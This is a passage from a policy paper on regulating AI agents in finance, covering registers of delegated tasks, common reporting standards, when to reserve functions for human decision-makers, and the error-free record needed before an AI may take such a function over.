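Regulators also need to know what firms have already delegated. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that include AI agents, recommends keeping a register of each delegated task, the reason for delegating it and the agent's record. It also requires that teams can return work to people easily and without stigma, because organisations under pressure to produce more tend to keep delegating more.

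A register is most useful if every firm reports in the same way. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI developers are delegating their own research to agents. The companies disclose this voluntarily and irregularly, each by its own measures, so policymakers cannot see how much has been delegated. The paper proposes a common standard for reporting who reviews the AI's work and who makes the decisions. It also finds that people still make the most consequential decisions at these companies, such as whether to release a model, even though agents write most of the code.

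Banks could report each year how many reserved decisions they made, how long these took and how often a person rejected the AI's recommendation. They should report immediately if a reserved decision took effect without an authorised person's approval.

### Adding and removing functions

A regulator should consider reserving a function when agents gain the power to execute it, when many firms adopt the same model for it, or when a near miss shows that existing limits do not work. Mills recommends that the FCA monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt its rules, and this monitoring would provide much of the information needed. After a serious near miss, a regulator could reserve the function for six months while it investigates, and keep the reservation only if a cost comparison supports it.

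To remove a function from the reserved list, the regulator needs evidence that the AI performs it well enough. If an AI makes no serious errors in n representative cases, the regulator can be 95% confident that its true rate of such errors is below about 3/n. For the £10 million payment above, reservation was not worthwhile if the difference in error rates was below 2.2 in a million. About 1.4 million payments without a serious error would establish this, even if people never made mistakes. CHAPS handles that many in about a week, although few are as large as £10 million. The test would also have to include days of market stress and simulated attacks, since a clean record on calm days is weak evidence of how the AI would perform in either.

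The same method would need about 300 resolutions without a serious error to show that an AI's error rate was below 1%, and large banks fail too rarely to provide that many. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest testing an authority's AI on set tasks and in exercises about hypothetical crises. Such tests can expose a bad AI, but they are weaker evidence that an AI is good, because whoever writes the scenario also decides which answers count as correct.

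An authority can collect better evidence by having the AI record its decision before officials make theirs, without showing them the AI's decision. Over several years, the authority could review the cases where the two disagreed. If the officials were rarely right in those cases and had lost valuable time, that would be a good reason to let the AI decide the smaller cases, with a cap on the possible loss. The officials should keep practising so that they can take the function back if the AI's results get worse.

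If a function is reserved for humans on grounds of legitimacy, even a perfect record by an AI is not enough to remove it from the reserved list. The legislature would have to decide to let an AI determine who bears the losses, and name the official who would answer for the result.
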